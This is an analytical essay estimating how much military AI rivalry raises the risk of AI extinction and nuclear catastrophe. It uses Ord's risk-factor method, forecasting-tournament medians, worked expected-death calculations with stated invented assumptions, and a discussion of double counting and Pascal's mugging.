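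In 2023 the charity gave $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security, and another fund gave the same amount on the charity's advice. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the resulting workshop, where officials and researchers played out a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030. They discussed measures such as a promise never to let armed autonomous systems fire first. One participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the years before.

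In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) considers AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk from military AI. Maas and colleagues had also ranked it above drone swarms. But a ranking doesn't show how large any of these risks is.

### Ord's risk-factor method

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), he explained that a risk factor can be measured by estimating how much the total risk would fall if the factor were removed and nothing else changed.

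Ord guessed that eliminating all chance of great-power war would cut the total risk by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total at one in six, so the cut would be about 1.7 percentage points. He thinks all natural dangers together, including asteroids and volcanoes, add far less than that.

For military AI, pressing the button would end armed forces' use of AI and the rivalry over it, but civilian companies would still compete. Ord's figure for war can't substitute for an estimate of this effect, because most of the danger of war would exist without AI, and military rivalry could make AI developers careless even without a war.

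A small proportional increase in a large risk can matter more than a doubling of a much smaller one. Ord estimated the existential risk at one in ten from AI and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. On those estimates, raising the AI risk by a twentieth adds 0.5 percentage points, while doubling the nuclear risk adds only 0.1. A reader who shares his estimates and cares mainly about extinction should therefore pay most attention to how military AI might indirectly raise the existential risk from AI, even though a false warning of a nuclear attack could lead to mass death much more directly.

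Ord called the idea of risk factors dangerous. Almost anything society cares about, including education, affects existential risk somehow, so people could use the idea to justify whatever work they already wanted to do. Military AI is much narrower than education, but someone who already dislikes autonomous weapons may still be too quick to see a link to extinction.

### Published estimates of the underlying risks

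The method requires a baseline estimate of the risk that military AI might raise or lower. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of several disasters. Some were experts on those dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

The table shows the median answers for the period to 2100 alongside Ord's estimates. Most of the medians come from a summary by Hadshar and the institute. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10 per cent of humanity, or over 800 million people, dies within five years. "Extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

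| Event | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts on that risk, 2022 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | no figure |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | no figure |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |

Ord's figures cover a period about 20 years longer and include disasters that people survive but never recover from, so they should be somewhat higher. These differences hardly explain why his figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters'. He reached it by combining a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of their future.

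Nobody can check these answers before 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. This may mean that lower estimates are more accurate, or only that superforecasters know how other superforecasters think. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how dangerous the world is in general. Few participants changed their minds, although the institute offered them money to persuade each other.

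The tournament is also old, having ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 to 1 per cent when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Those who now expect it sooner than they did in 2022 might give a higher figure today.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Among those asked about the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5 per cent. The average was about three times as high because some respondents gave very large numbers. In a 2024 study of nuclear risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert saw a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster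 saw a 1 per cent chance.

None of these surveys included a question on how much military AI adds to the risk. The closest estimate is a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, which Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* cited in 2026. It put the chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035 at 75 per cent. Such an attack would be far too small to count as a global catastrophe. Any figure for how much military AI changes the surveys' baseline risks is therefore a guess.

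### Expected deaths and the break-even point

The following example shows what such a guess implies. It makes five assumptions.

1. AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. This is Ord's figure, with his other kinds of existential disaster treated as extinction.
2. Military rivalry raises that risk by a twentieth. This number is invented, since the race model doesn't supply one.
3. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, roughly the present population.
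4. Military AI also causes 200,000 near-term deaths. This number is invented too, and equals more than a thousand strikes as deadly as the one on Minab.
5. Every death counts the same, and people who would have been born later don't count.

A twentieth of 10 per cent is 0.5 percentage points. Multiplying 0.005 by 8.2 billion people gives 41 million expected deaths, about 200 times the near-term toll. This figure is an average over possible outcomes. In this example, the rivalry has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 99.5 per cent chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives.

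The figure of one twentieth is invented, so it is more useful to ask how small an effect would still matter as much as the near-term deaths. Dividing 200,000 deaths by a world population of 8.2 billion gives about 0.0000244, or 0.0024 percentage points. Someone who starts at 10 per cent would need to believe only that rivalry raises the risk to 10.0024 per cent, a change too small for any survey to detect.

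### Nuclear war and lower AI baselines

The same calculation for nuclear war requires an assumed death toll. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe implies at least 820 million deaths. If military AI raises the superforecasters' 4 per cent probability by a twentieth, or 0.2 percentage points, it adds about 1.6 million expected deaths at that death toll. If the war killed five billion people, as some researchers fear, it would add 10 million.

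A reader may also think extinction from AI is far less likely than Ord does. One of the lowest published estimates is James Fodor's, which Hadshar lists as 0.0005 per cent by 2120, or one in 200,000. The table compares these cases.

| Event and baseline | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths from a rise of a twentieth | Rise in the baseline needed to equal 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, 10% (Ord) | 8.2 billion | 41 million | 0.02% |
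| AI extinction, 0.38% (superforecasters) | 8.2 billion | 1.6 million | 0.6% |
| AI extinction, 0.0005% (Fodor) | 8.2 billion | about 2,000 | 490% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, 4% (superforecasters) | 820 million | 1.6 million | 0.6% |
| Smaller nuclear war, 5% (experts, 2024) | 10 million | 25,000 | 40% |

The last column gives the rise as a share of the baseline. For someone who accepts Fodor's figure, rivalry would have to make extinction almost six times as likely to add as many expected deaths as a war that kills 200,000 people. Even removing all danger of extinction from AI would save only 41,000 lives in expectation. That reader can accept the arithmetic and still have good reason to care more about wrongful strikes and nuclear war than about AI takeover.

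The number of expected deaths depends heavily on the assumed death toll. The smaller nuclear war has a higher baseline than the superforecasters' figure for a nuclear catastrophe, but far fewer expected deaths, because the calculation uses the minimum toll of 10 million. An actual war might kill many more.

### What else changes the answer

The figure of 200,000 deaths isn't tied to a period, while the baselines cover decades. If military AI killed 20,000 people a year for 75 years, the near-term total would be 1.5 million and the break-even point would rise to about 0.018 percentage points. This hardly matters to someone whose baseline is 10 per cent, but the near-term deaths would almost equal the 1.6 million expected deaths from extinction at the superforecasters' baseline. Calling a harm "near-term" can make it look smaller than it is if it continues for the rest of the century.

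Military AI could also lower the risk, if an accident frightened governments into regulating AI or if better warning systems prevented a nuclear war. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that rivalry raises AI extinction risk by a twentieth and a 40 per cent chance that it lowers it by the same amount. The expected rise is then a fifth as large, and the expected deaths fall from 41 million to about 8 million. At even odds, both are zero. When the baseline risk is high, the direction of the effect therefore matters more than its exact size.

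The near-term effect could also be positive, since robots could replace soldiers who would otherwise die. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* argues that the danger of starting or escalating a war, perhaps a nuclear one, far outweighs the lives saved. That may be right, but it depends on the same unmeasured increase in risk. An army might also fight more often if it expected to lose fewer of its own people.

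Someone who counts future generations, as Bostrom does, will find that the break-even point almost vanishes.

### Counting the same deaths twice

Adding the rows of the table together, or adding an effect on great-power war to one on nuclear war, would count some deaths twice. For example, deaths in a war between the United States and China that became nuclear would count towards both great-power war and nuclear war.

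Causes can also overlap. A disaster might happen only if two countries are close to war and a developer has skipped its safety tests. Removing either cause would prevent it, so by Ord's method each contributes all of the risk. Both results are correct, but adding them would give twice the actual risk. Ord points out that, for this reason, the contributions of different risk factors don't have to add up to the total.

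The baseline may already include the effect of rivalry, since Ord knew that countries were competing over AI when he settled on 10 per cent. If that figure includes a rise of a twentieth, the risk without rivalry would be 10 divided by 1.05, or about 9.52 per cent. Rivalry would then account for 0.48 percentage points and 39 million expected deaths, slightly fewer than before. Adding another 0.5 points to report a total of 10.5 per cent would count the effect twice.

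It is unclear whether Ord's figure covers only AI that seizes control or other dangers too, a question raised in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. If it includes AI that upsets the nuclear balance, an analyst who adds a separate allowance for AI in nuclear command counts that danger twice. The safest approach is to estimate the total risk with and without military AI, then subtract.

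In *The Precipice Revisited*, from February 2024, Ord said that none of his risk estimates had changed much. He thought nuclear risk had gone up, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He thought the picture for AI was mixed, because governments had begun to take the danger seriously but the largest technology companies had begun to race. Blaming military rivalry for all of that racing would overstate the rivalry's effect.

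### Whether a guess should outweigh documented deaths

Many people will object to a method that lets an invented figure of one twentieth outweigh the children killed at Minab. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet, and whenever you doubt him he promises more. If you decide by multiplying the reward by a fixed chance that he is honest, he can always name a reward large enough to make you hand over the wallet.

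The grants for the workshop show how this could happen. If $200,000 lowered the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by one in ten million, it saved 82 lives in expectation, at about $2,400 each, which is less than the most effective health charities need to save a life. If the true effect was a hundred times smaller, each life cost about $240,000. No evidence could distinguish the two cases, so a donor could make the grants look excellent or poor by choosing a different estimate.

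Estimates of very small probabilities also vary with the wording of the question. A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes a survey in which members of the public put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when asked for percentages. A difference that large would turn 41 million expected deaths into 41. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts less, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

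*A critique of The Precipice* objects that experts who estimate existential risks get no feedback on their guesses, and that no evidence shows forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. Its four authors disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none. Some feared that such figures create false confidence and lead to bad decisions.

The best argument for estimating the risk is that counting only documented deaths would be worse. Nobody has died in a nuclear war since 1945, so by that rule preventing one would be worth nothing. Governments rightly spend money on hotlines and safer warning systems anyway. Anyone who refuses to estimate a risk and then ignores it has treated it as zero.

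The comparison with Pascal's mugging is also fairly weak. A rise of 0.5 percentage points is one in 200, and people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The mugger can make up for any low probability by promising a larger reward, but the number of people alive today limits the stakes here. The problem still arises for someone who counts all future generations, or who relies on a rise as small as 0.0024 percentage points.

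This reply answers the complaint that the probability is small, but not the one that it is invented. Better evidence about how military AI affects the risk would help more than a more precise calculation. We have a good deal of evidence for nuclear war, because officers have had to judge real false alarms and armed forces are putting AI close to the systems that produce them. We have much less for extinction. Trump's decision in May 2026 to scrap safety reviews because he feared they would help China suggests that rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the increase is a twentieth, or even a thousandth.

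Expected deaths can guide spending, but they don't determine whether a particular act is right. An army that bombs a school because nobody updated a database has wronged the people it killed, even if there is a larger danger elsewhere. Comparing expected deaths also makes the two concerns seem to compete for money more often than they do. A charity with $100,000 to give has to choose between them, but a defence ministry can afford to check both its targets and its nuclear warning software.
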